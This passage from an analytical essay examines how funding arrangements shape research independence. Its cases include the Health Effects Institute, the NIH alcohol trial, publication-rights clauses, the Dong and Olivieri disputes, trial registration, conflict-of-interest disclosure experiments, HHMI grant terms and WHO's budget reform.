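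The researchers had also raised the money in the central pool themselves. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the plant stops paying, but not whether a compulsory levy on plants would work as well. Plants that had to pay into the pool might have lobbied to control it.

The biggest difference from research is that the regulator told the auditors which pollutants to measure. A second team could also repeat the measurements days later. Scientists choose what to measure, and rechecking their results can't cover studies that were never done. Paying scientists for accuracy would also require knowing the right answer, which is usually what the research is supposed to find out. The Gujarat system suits work with a fixed question and a standard method, such as safety tests on a product or a repeat analysis of an existing dataset. It is less useful when a funder has steered a field away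 from a question.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston has acted as an intermediary between funders and researchers for more than 45 years, and its researchers choose the methods and interpret the results. It grew out of talks in 1978 and 1979 between the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle exhaust, and car industry chief executives. Both sides wanted science they could trust. HEI opened in 1980 under Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. EPA has typically paid half of HEI's budget, and vehicle and engine makers have paid the other half.

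According to a Health Effects Institute presentation, the EPA administrator and the main industry sponsors must both approve the members of the institute's board. The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. The institute's *Update Summer 2020* (2020) reports that Karen Seto, a Yale geographer, and Richard Meserve, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, joined the board in 2020 after both sets of sponsors had approved them. The board itself chose a new chair for one of the committees.

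Under this arrangement, each side can block a board member it considers biased, but neither can install one of its own. A carmaker that wanted a friendly scientist on a committee would have to work through a board that its regulator had also approved.

The research committee invites proposals, picks studies through open competition and oversees them. The board gives final approval for funding after reviewing the selection process. A separate review committee examines each finished report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. Because its members did not choose the study, they have less reason to defend it.

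HEI's charter, as quoted by EPA, requires it to "provide the results to the public and interested governmental agencies." HEI publishes a report on every study it funds, whether the findings are positive or negative, and attaches the review committee's commentary. That commentary makes it harder for an investigator to oversell a result or for a sponsor to bury one.

The sponsors have more say over which questions get studied. HEI consults them when it writes its five-year research plan, and a federal award record reproduced by HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants, describes HEI's goal as addressing research needs "identified by HEI's public and private sponsors." Having two rival sponsors gives some protection, since each can raise a subject the other would avoid. But this doesn't protect questions that neither wants to ask, such as whether EPA had been too slow to catch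 carmakers cheating on emissions tests.

### The reanalysis of the air pollution studies

HEI's best-known project began with a dispute over other people's research. In 1993, a Harvard team that had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A 1995 study used American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults in 154 cities and found a 17% difference associated with fine particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. The EPA relied partly on these results when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

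Critics in industry and Congress wanted the original data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so they could not release the records to everyone. EPA urged Harvard and the cancer society to let other analysts test the findings, and in April 1997 a Harvard dean asked HEI to organize a reanalysis. The cancer society later made the same request.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the institute tried to make the result credible to both sides. The board appointed a nine-member expert panel that excluded anyone who had worked on the original studies but included Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, who had both published doubts about the evidence. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The panel checked the leading candidates for advocacy on the new limits, close ties to the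 original researchers and authorship of EPA's scientific review, then chose a Canadian team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

HEI presented the analysis plan for public comment before the main work began. The original researchers supplied their data and answered questions but did not run any of the new analyses. Auditors compared a sample of the data with the original records, and a special review panel examined the finished report.

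The Canadian team reproduced the main results almost exactly:

| Study | Original increase in deaths | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 26% | 28% |
| American Cancer Society | 17% | 18% |

The team then tried many other ways of analyzing the data. Adding factors such as exercise and marital status made little difference. But the link with fine particles weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighboring cities or included sulfur dioxide, another pollutant from burning fuel. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. It also found a stronger link among people who had not finished high school. HEI therefore confirmed the central finding but also reported results that critics of the particle limits could use.

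The confirmation hurt industry, though not mainly the companies that paid HEI. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* identifies the operators of fossil-fuel power plants as the businesses with a lot to lose from the Six Cities findings. HEI's industry sponsors made vehicles and engines. Exhaust also contains fine particles, so the result was still inconvenient for them, but less threatening than a finding about cars alone would have been. The reanalysis suited HEI's other sponsor, EPA, which had already based a rule on the studies.

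HEI continued to publish unwelcome findings. In 2009, it released an extended analysis of the cancer society data suggesting that deaths from heart disease among people exposed to fine particles might be much higher than previously thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009). HEI has also disagreed with EPA, which in 2018 proposed a rule that could have stopped the agency from relying on studies whose data were not public, such as the Six Cities study. In 2020 comments, HEI objected that good reviews use the full range of studies instead of excluding strong ones over data access.

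These examples show that HEI can publish findings its sponsors would not welcome, but there is no comparison group to show how often it would have done so under a different design. Most available accounts of its procedures also come from HEI itself or EPA.

### HEI's funding in 2025 and 2026

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is still operating, but the balance between its sponsors has shifted. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists EPA and 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors of its research program, compared with 28 companies in 2000. EPA's grants for the main air pollution program fell from $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.2 million the following year, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. If all the industry money went to that program, EPA's share fell from 45% to 30%. EPA also paid HEI $5.1 million for separate energy research, so it still supplied more than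 half of HEI's total income.

Part of the fall may be due to timing, because a new EPA award began in September 2025. But that award is worth $15 million over five years, or $3 million a year. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) puts the 2015–2020 award at $25 million, or about $5 million a year. If industry contributions stayed the same, EPA would pay for about 36% of the main program at the new rate.

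An intermediary can protect its researchers from the risk that a sponsor won't renew its funding, but the intermediary still faces that risk. HEI has little money in reserve to use if a sponsor leaves. In June 2025, it had $2.1 million in assets without donor restrictions, enough for less than two months of spending.

The interests of the EPA and the carmakers could also converge. The award record lists the grant under EPA goals that include "restore American energy dominance" and "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs." These are general agency priorities, and there is no sign that they have affected a study. But a regulator that mainly wanted to help carmakers would do less to offset their influence, even if it provided exactly half the money.

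HEI has continued to publish so far. In 2026 it released reports on air quality and groundwater near oil and gas wells, a sensitive subject for two of its other supporters, ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute.

### The alcohol trial that NIH stopped

In June 2018, NIH ended a trial designed to test whether a daily drink prevents heart disease. The researchers had planned to randomly assign about 7,800 people to have one drink a day or none and follow them for about six years. A randomized trial was a reasonable way to study the question, because moderate drinkers often live healthier lives in other ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of alcohol with surveys.

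Five large alcohol companies, including Anheuser-Busch InBev and Heineken, pledged about two-thirds of the trial's roughly $100 million budget. Their money went through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a charity that Congress created to raise private funds for NIH's work. Officially, the companies had no say in the research.

In March 2018, the New York Times reported that NIH officials and outside scientists had pitched the trial to alcohol executives in 2013 and 2014 as a chance to show that moderate drinking was safe. NIH policy barred employees from soliciting donations. A group of advisers to the NIH director investigated and found that officials had been in close contact with the companies and with Kenneth Mukamal, the Harvard researcher who would lead the trial, before NIH opened the competition for the grant. Some officials had hidden this from colleagues.

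The advisers concluded that these contacts appeared to have tilted the trial toward finding a benefit. The trial was also too small and too short to give a reliable answer about cancer, which alcohol can cause, so its results could have shown fewer heart attacks among drinkers without revealing a harm that outweighed this benefit. Mukamal defended the trial's integrity. Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew its money shortly before NIH stopped the trial, which had enrolled only about 100 people.

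In the alcohol trial, a charity acted as intermediary between the companies and the researchers, but only after officials had settled on a trial the companies would want to pay for. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World had the same problem, since its president negotiated its purpose with Philip Morris International before the bylaws existed. The alcohol companies did not have to change the trial's design, because people who needed their money had already anticipated what they wanted.

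If the trial had gone ahead, the intermediary might have made matters worse. The study would have carried the name of the world's largest public funder of medical research, so readers might have been less wary of it than of a study that brewers had paid for directly.

### Which features matter

The three arrangements differ in several ways:

| Feature | Gujarat | HEI | Alcohol trial |
|---|---|---|---|
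| Payers' interests | Plants did not pay | A regulator and the industry it regulates | Companies that wanted the same answer |
| Who chose the researchers | Random draw | A committee the sponsors did not appoint | Officials who had courted the donors |
| Could a payer withdraw? | No | Yes, at renewal | Yes, and one did |
| Checks on the work | Surprise rechecks of 20% of visits | A separate committee reviews every study | Routine review missed the problem, which reporters exposed |

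Three cases with so many differences can't show which feature matters most. There are reasons to think each of them helps, though.

An intermediary risks less funding by publishing an inconvenient result when its sponsors have opposing interests. Suppose two sponsors each give it $5 million a year, and a report makes one of them 10 percentage points less likely to renew. If the report makes the other 10 points more likely to renew, the expected loss is zero. If both dislike the report equally, the expected loss is $1 million a year. A pleased sponsor probably reacts less strongly than an angry one, so the effects won't cancel completely. Five companies and a public agency backed the alcohol trial, but none of them had a reason to push for a design that would find harm.

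A payer can still influence which studies are funded if it controls who is appointed to choose them. Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) approve its board but not its committees, so they are two steps away from the choice of a study. An intermediary also needs to control every route by which the payer's money reaches researchers, which the tobacco council's board did not. It needs to be in place before anyone agrees on the research question.

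A pooled budget does the most good when payers can't cut it after a result they dislike. HEI's budget is pooled but voluntary, and EPA's smaller award shows how little protection that gives. A compulsory levy would protect research better. Since 2005, drug companies in Italy have had to pay 5% of what they spend on promoting medicines to doctors into a fund at the national medicines agency. The fund supports research on questions that companies tend to neglect, such as rare diseases and direct comparisons between drugs. A levy shifts some control to whoever runs the fund, so a government that wanted a particular answer could still misuse it. Most charitable research also couldn't be funded this way, because nobody can force a foundation to pay.

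Checks on the work catch distortion that the other features miss, but they cost money. In the year to June 2025, HEI spent about $1.5 million on selecting, managing and reviewing studies, compared with $4.8 million on the studies themselves. A small field may not be able to afford checks on every project. It could instead recheck a random fifth of them, as Gujarat did, which deters distortion as long as researchers don't know in advance which projects will be rechecked.

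A foundation that wanted to copy HEI would have to find a rival willing to share the cost. The foundation that promotes cleaner cooking stoves might approach one that wants poor families to switch to gas, and the two could appoint a board they both trusted to commission trials of the stoves and of gas. The stove foundation would give up the power to choose a sympathetic team. In return, people who doubted its stoves would have a reason to accept a favorable result.

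## Do publication rights, registration and disclosure protect unwelcome results?

Few funders will find a rival to share the cost of an independent body. Researchers who take money directly from a funder can still negotiate the right to publish, register a study before it starts and tell readers who paid for it.

### What a publication clause can say

The mildest publication clause requires researchers to notify the funder before submitting a paper. A stronger one gives the funder time to comment on the draft, though the researchers can ignore the comments. The funder may also have the right to delay submission for a fixed period. The strongest clause requires the funder's written approval, which amounts to a veto.

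Sponsors say they need time before publication to file patents and remove trade secrets. In multi-hospital trials, they may also want to stop one hospital from publishing its own patients' results before the whole trial ends. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, accept a pending patent or an unfinished multi-hospital trial as grounds for a temporary delay, but not an unexplained appeal to confidentiality. They also say a pending patent cannot excuse withholding results completely. Most American and Canadian research universities allow delays only for preparing patent applications and protecting the sponsor's confidential information, according to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*. The universities' written policies usually limit delays to less than six months.

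### How common restrictive terms are

In 2004, Michelle Mello of Harvard and her colleagues asked 122 US medical schools which terms they would accept in contracts for company-funded trials, and 107 replied. Croasdale (2005), in *Drug trial agreements called into question*, reports that 93% would refuse to let a sponsor block publication, 89% would refuse to let it revise the paper, and 96% would accept a time-limited review period.

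The schools were less strict about who writes the paper. Half would let the sponsor draft it, according to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*. PsychiatryOnline's *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* (2005) reports that 24% would let the sponsor insert its own statistical analysis, 47% would not and 29% were unsure. A sponsor that writes the first draft and supplies the statistics has much less need to block publication.

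Mello's team did not check the administrators' descriptions of their standards against signed contracts. FDAnews' *Publishing Policies Vary Among Research Institutions, Survey Says* reports that 69% of the administrators said competition for research money created pressure to compromise on contract language.

Kasenda and colleagues read 647 protocols, or plans, for trials involving companies, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to reject a paper or at least to review it, and only 39 (9%) left the researchers unconstrained.

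The 86% combines vetoes with simple rights to review, because the wording was often too vague to separate them, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Mello's survey. An earlier study of 88 Danish protocols, which Kasenda and colleagues cite, found that the sponsor could have prevented publication in half of the trials. Vetoes therefore seem to have been common in at least one country.

It's also unclear how much the clauses affected publication. Researchers published 61% of the trials with a restrictive agreement and 72% of those without constraints. Only 39 trials had no constraints, so chance could easily explain the gap.

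A right to publish also protects less when researchers can't see all the data. Duke Health reports that in a 2002 survey of academic medical centers, a median of only 1% of agreements guaranteed authors of multicenter studies access to all the trial's data. A researcher with a right to publish but no such guarantee may have to rely on the sponsor's account of what happened at other hospitals.

### Coca-Cola's research agreements

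A company can also stop a study before there is anything to publish. *Always read the small print* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) analyzed five agreements between Coca-Cola and four North American universities. US Right to Know, a consumer group that investigates the food industry and employs one of the co-authors, found the agreements among 87,013 pages obtained through freedom of information requests.

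Coca-Cola said publicly that it had no right to prevent publication. Its research agreements mostly gave it the right to comment, and one let it delay a paper by up to 120 days to protect a patent or other proprietary interests. But they let the company end a study early without giving a reason, in one case on 15 days' notice. Under the agreement for a study of sports drinks in Louisiana, the researchers would then have had to hand over the data and any unfinished work. Because the company also received regular progress reports, it could have anticipated an unfavorable result and ended the study before the researchers had a paper to publish.

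Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola had used termination clauses to suppress unfavourable findings, and they note that such clauses are common in commercial contracts. The company repeated that it had no right to prevent publication and did not make funding conditional on results (Mahase, 2019, *Coca-Cola contracts could allow it to “quash” unfavourable research findings*). The investigators on another Coca-Cola study, which compared childhood obesity across countries, likewise say that the company's only requirement was that the study be global. They describe their precautions, including an outside advisory board, in *International Study of Childhood Obesity, Lifestyle and the Environment (ISCOLE)*.

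Researchers can sometimes get a bad clause removed. Coca-Cola's draft agreement with the University of Toronto would have let the company "review and approve (or reject)" any communication about the grant. John Sievenpiper, the researcher, objected that this was "very restrictive for being an 'unrestricted grant'," and the company agreed to replace it with a duty to consult in good faith. The change took many emails, and a researcher with no other funding might not have persisted.

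### Betty Dong and the thyroid drug

In the late 1980s, Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), compared Synthroid, the leading thyroid hormone pill, with three cheaper versions. Synthroid's maker, later called Boots Pharmaceuticals, paid for the study and presumably hoped its drug would prove better. Dong's team gave 22 women all four products in turn, for six weeks each, and found the products equivalent. The team estimated that switching to the cheaper versions could save American patients $356 million a year.

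Dong had signed a contract that required the company's written consent to publish. Boots argued that the study was badly flawed and complained to the university, which investigated and found only minor problems. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* accepted the paper and scheduled it for January 1995. Boots threatened to sue, and university lawyers told the researchers that they would have to defend themselves. Dong withdrew the paper shortly before it was due to appear. The company then published its own analysis of her data, with the opposite conclusion. It relented only after the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the dispute in 1996, and Dong's paper came out in 1997, more than six years after the study ended.

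UCSF did defend its researchers when another company, Immune Response, brought a $7 million legal action in 2000. The researchers had found that the company's AIDS vaccine did not work. They refused to insert the company's statistical analysis and published without some of the data, which the company had withheld. The university filed a counterclaim, arguing that the contract allowed publication, and the case ended after that. These researchers had a better contract than Dong and an employer willing to defend it. Both probably mattered, since few scientists can afford to fight a drug company in court, even with a favorable contract.

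### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from patients who need regular blood transfusions. The drug company Apotex helped pay for the trials. Olivieri spoke out even though one of her contracts barred her from revealing results without Apotex's consent until a year after the trial ended.

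In 1996, Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. The hospital's ethics board told her to inform them. Apotex disputed her reading of the data, ended the trials and threatened legal action if she told the patients. She told them anyway, and in 1998 she published her findings, including evidence that the drug might worsen liver scarring.

The University of Toronto was then discussing a large donation from Apotex. The hospital removed Olivieri as head of her program in January 1999 and restored her later that month after outside scientists protested. A review commissioned by the hospital had criticized her conduct, but a 2001 inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers defended it and found that the hospital and the university had failed to support her effectively.

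Some scientists shared Apotex's view of the drug. European regulators approved deferiprone in 1999 and American regulators in 2011, for patients whom other treatments did not help enough. This suggests the company had a real scientific case, which it could have made by publishing a reply. *Industry-University Collaborations* reports that after the dispute, the university and its affiliated hospitals banned contract clauses that let sponsors "suppress or otherwise censor research results."

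### Registering a trial

A team registers a trial by entering its design, including the primary outcome (the main thing it will measure), in a public database before the results are known. The largest such database is ClinicalTrials.gov, which grew out of a 1997 US law. Registration makes it harder to hide a trial, because outsiders can see that it exists, and harder to choose a favorable outcome afterward. Suppose a heart drug does nothing and a team measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%.

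Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded to test drugs and supplements for heart disease. Researchers registered all the trials published from 2000 onward before publication, and none of the earlier ones.

| Result on the primary outcome | Before 2000 | 2000 and later |
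|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that outcome as the main one, the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones.

But registration began at the same time as other changes, and the study can't separate their effects. Kaplan and Irvin doubt that tougher comparisons explain the fall, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. Industry support doesn't explain it either, because companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the later trials, which should have made favorable results more likely. Improvements in routine heart care are a better alternative explanation, because they leave a new drug less room to help. The institute also became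 more involved in designing trials.

The choice of outcomes also changed. Judging from Kaplan and Irvin's list, about half of the early trials measured intermediate signs such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival. Only four of the later trials did. But this change can't fully explain the drop in favorable results. Among trials that measured events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, roughly seven of 14 found a benefit before 2000, compared with one of 21 afterward.

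Disappointing results are common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 such trials significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably contributed to the fall in positive results among heart trials, but nobody knows how much. Because a public agency funded the heart trials, the fall is better evidence that registration restrains researchers' own optimism than that it protects them from a funder.

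### Accepting a paper before the results

A registered report goes further. Researchers send a journal their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. Reviewers can demand changes, and the journal then commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the team follows the plan.

The best evidence on the results of registered reports comes from psychology. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps because researchers doubted the earlier findings, but even those that weren't replications supported their hypothesis only about half the time. Researchers might also choose this format for riskier ideas. Still, a 52-point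 gap is hard to explain unless many null results were reworked or are missing from the ordinary literature.

A journal's commitment to publish a registered report whatever the results helps a researcher worried about a funder, because nobody can claim that a null result was too dull to publish. But the commitment doesn't bind the funder. A company with a veto or a right to end the study could still use it, so the researcher also needs a good contract.

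### Telling readers who paid

Disclosure relies on readers to adjust for possible bias rather than changing the research itself, but readers often lack the information to do so. Kasenda and colleagues could read the agreements for 268 published trials, and the journal articles for 197 of these trials (74%) did not mention the agreement. In another 25 articles, the authors suggested that they had faced no constraints, but the protocols for 18 of those trials documented some. Contracts can also forbid disclosure. Willie Soon's barred the Smithsonian from naming his funder without permission.

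Accurate disclosure can also backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes two experiments that Cain ran with George Loewenstein and Don Moore. In the first, 147 students played advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested values to estimators, who saw the jars only briefly from a distance. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The second experiment used house prices and had 261 participants. The table shows the average advice.

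| What advisers were paid for | Coin jars (true average $18.16) | Houses (true average about $190,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | About $204,500 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $236,137 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $255,394 |

Advisers exaggerated more when estimators knew about the advisers' conflict of interest. Some may have expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. Others may have felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. Warned estimators trusted the advice about the coins less, but not enough to offset the exaggeration, and their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

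Disclosure can also make people feel obliged to follow bad advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports an experiment in which advisers gained if people chose the worse of two lotteries. Of those who received the bad advice, 52% followed it when the adviser did not disclose this conflict of interest and 81% when the adviser did. People who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but they did not want to seem to accuse the adviser of corruption by rejecting it. The effect was weaker when people chose in private or had time to think, so it probably matters less for someone reading a journal article than for a patient facing a doctor.

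Later experiments gave mixed results. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found as much deception with disclosure as without it. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure reduced bias where the norm advisers saw was putting clients first and increased it where the norm was self-interest. A direct repeat of the house-price experiment again found that disclosure made advice more biased, but found little effect on the people receiving the advice.

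Cain and Banker (2020) replied that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. In medicine, bias is often unintentional and harder to spot. That is true of most funded research too. A reader who learns that a company paid for a trial still doesn't know how much to discount the result, if at all. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people handled conflicted advice better when they could compare it with advice from someone they knew to be unbiased. For research, that comparison would be an independent study of the same question. I would keep disclosure, because readers and reviewers need it to find such comparisons, but I wouldn't rely on it to correct for a paper's bias.

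### Where each tool acts

The table ranks the tools by how early they can counter a funder's influence.

| Tool | Where it acts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Registered report | Design, analysis and the journal's decision | The funder ends the study or vetoes the paper |
| Registration | Choice of outcomes, and a public record of the study | The team never publishes |
| Right to publish | The funder's decision about the finished paper | The team stays silent to protect its next grant |
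| Disclosure | The reader's judgment | Readers don't know how much to adjust |

The tools work best together. If a trial is registered but its researchers have no right to publish, an unwelcome result may leave only a registry entry with no results and no explanation. Researchers who have full publication rights but haven't registered their trial can still pick the most flattering outcome to report. None of the tools affects which questions get funded. The foundation that promotes cooking stoves could register all twelve of its studies on persuading families to buy one, guarantee the researchers' right to publish and disclose all its funding, and the studies would still not show whether the stoves prevent lung disease.

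## Does longer, unrestricted or more varied funding make researchers freer?

A researcher with a strong publication clause can still keep quiet to protect her next grant. Funders could weaken that incentive by giving money for longer, attaching fewer conditions, or making sure that grantees have other support. The best research on grant terms is about whether those terms make scientists more adventurous, which is a related but different question.

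### Scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, would almost certainly fail. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, knowing his funding would end if he had no strong results in time. The method worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

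Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether a different kind of grant would lead more scientists to take such gambles. They compared scientists who relied mainly on NIH with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biomedical research. HHMI investigators stay at their universities, but their funding comes on very different terms:

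| | Typical NIH project grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three years | Five years, usually renewed at least once |
| What it pays for | A particular project | A person, who may change direction |
| First review | Like any other | Lenient |
| After a failed renewal | The money stops | The money tapers off over two years |
| Feedback | Some | Detailed, from leading scientists |

HHMI picks people who are already doing extremely well, so average scientists would make a poor comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding and career age. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators, and dropped 49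 people who had no good match.

An HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% in the life sciences by 97%. The gap opened only four or five years after the appointment, by which time many NIH grants would have ended. HHMI investigators also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that ranked below their least-cited earlier work. They also moved further from their old subjects. Of the keywords on their later papers, 8.5% had also appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners.

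The extra failures are evidence that HHMI did not simply pick better scientists, who should have failed less often. But Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that HHMI's judges were good at spotting people who were about to try something new.

The study also can't show which of HHMI's terms made the difference, because investigators got them all together. A scientist might try a strange idea because she has five years, because nobody holds her to a project plan, or because she would have two years to find other money if HHMI dropped her. HHMI's larger budgets might also let her hire someone to work on it. First appointments varied from three to seven years, but the length depended on academic rank, so the most senior people got the longest appointments. Per dollar of funding, HHMI investigators published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists.

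### A survey about imaginary grants

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) used hypothetical grants to separate the effects of a grant's size and length. They surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 of the largest US research universities. Each professor considered a grant of between $100,000 and $2 million, lasting between two and ten years, with the amount and length set at random. The professors could spend the grant on any research, and they chose from a list of five the two most important changes it would let them make.

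Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but not untenured ones. Doubling a grant's length raised the share choosing riskier work by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. This makes sense because someone who comes up for tenure in three years can't wait ten for a risky project to produce results. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand their current projects and less likely to start in new directions. Only 17% chose to make their work more accurate or reliable, and neither the size nor the length of the grant affected that choice.

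Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% moved the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

Myers and Tham also asked professors how much grant money they would give up for more time. On average, they would give up about $50,000 for an extra year, on grants that averaged about $780,000. In 2015, part of NIH introduced grants that lasted about 30% longer and paid 10–20% less in total, and researchers had mixed reactions. Myers and Tham think a grant's design probably affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do with the money.

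Nobody in the survey received any money, and people may be poor judges of what they would do with a grant. Only about 3% of the invited professors completed the survey, though they were similar to the others in grants and publications. The small effects don't contradict the HHMI study, because HHMI changed many terms at once and by much more than 30%.

### Risk-taking and inconvenient results

Both studies measure willingness to take scientific risks, but neither measures willingness to publish a result that a funder dislikes, and one doesn't imply the other. Capecchi's reviewers expected his project to fail, but they were delighted when it worked. A funder may be unhappy with a successful study if it shows that the funder's favorite program is useless. HHMI had no product to sell and no strategy for reducing poverty, so its investigators had few opportunities to produce an inconvenient result.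 The survey's question about accuracy comes closest to measuring willingness to publish such results, but a team can do very careful work and then not publish it.

Longer grants also have a mixed effect on how much the risk of losing renewal discourages publication. Suppose a team receives $1 million a year, and a paper would cut its chance of renewal by 20 percentage points. The expected loss is $0.6 million if the next grant lasts three years and $1.4 million if it lasts seven. But a team with a seven-year grant comes up for renewal less often, and if it publishes in the second year, it has five years to look for other money. In the sixth year, it has more reason to hold the paper back than a team on short grants.

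### WHO's attempt to regain control of its budget

WHO has been trying to regain control over its spending. Its member states pay dues, known as assessed contributions, which are its most flexible income. It also receives voluntary contributions, which donors mostly earmark, as the Gates Foundation does with its polio grants. Voluntary contributions rose from about 20% of the budget in 1950 to 80% by 2017, according to a speech by WHO's director-general summarized by People's Health Movement (2026), a network of health activists.

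In 2022, WHO's member states agreed to raise their dues in stages to cover 50% of its core budget by 2030–2031. They have approved a 20% increase for 2024–2025 and another for 2026–2027. Dues covered 16% of the core budget in 2020–2021 (WHO, 2025).

The United States, WHO's largest donor, announced its withdrawal in January 2025, between those two decisions. It was due to provide about $751 million for 2024–2025, including $261 million in dues, according to Health Policy Watch. It did not pay the dues. WHO cut its 2026–2027 core budget, which excludes polio eradication and emergency operations, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

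That cut makes the reform look more successful than it is, because WHO moved closer to its 50% target partly by planning to do less. Devex's *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years* reports that the second increase added roughly $180 million, which implies total dues of about $1.1 billion. That is 26% of the smaller budget but would have been only 20% of the original one.

Members also have to pay the dues they agreed to. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) acknowledges that slower payment of dues had made WHO rely more on highly earmarked money. Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*, published before the May 2026 meeting of member states, puts dues at 17%, but doesn't specify whether this means dues owed or received. It also reports that 91% of voluntary contributions had the tightest restrictions. After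 the US withdrawal, WHO therefore had less money and less control over how to spend it.

WHO has also tried to attract more donors. By May 2025, its first investment round had drawn about $1.9 billion in pledges, according to UN News (2025). But Germany later halved its contribution, and China is now the largest payer of dues, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). China could withhold its dues, as the United States did. Higher dues also give more influence to governments, some of which have pressed WHO to change unflattering health statistics. It is too early to tell whether the reform will affect what WHO publishes, and the budget crisis will make any effect hard to detect.

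### Endowments and long guarantees

An endowment removes more renewal risk than any grant. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton began with a gift of about $5 million from two department store owners in 1930, and its scholars don't have to teach or win grants. Few donors can afford an endowment like this. An institution that spends 4% of its endowment each year needs $100 million to support a budget of $4 million, so the donor has to give 25 years of funding at once.

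Researchers do not seem to have tested whether endowed institutes publish more inconvenient results than institutes that depend on grants. The comparison would be difficult because endowed institutes tend to be prestigious, and their scientists could find other jobs if they upset someone. An endowment also does not change an institution's outlook. Philip Morris International's final payment to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, for example, left the foundation's outlook unchanged.

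In 2017, HHMI extended its terms from five years to seven, arguing that scientists would take more risks, according to Nature. Few funders do anything similar. Myers and Tham found that less than 1.5% of 222,041 grants to large US universities between 2000 and 2012 lasted more than six years and were worth under $1 million. Their survey and the HHMI comparison come closest to measuring what multi-year guarantees do, and both concern risk-taking.

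A guarantee also depends on the funder's willingness to keep it. Philip Morris International cut its twelve-year pledge after three years. A funder could make its promise credible by paying all the money at the start, or by placing it with a third party that releases it on a fixed schedule.

### Notice before a funder leaves

HHMI tapers a scientist's funding over two years after she loses her appointment, so she can keep her laboratory open while she tries to replace some of the money. This makes displeasing the funder less risky. The HHMI comparison cannot show how much the taper contributed, because every investigator had it.

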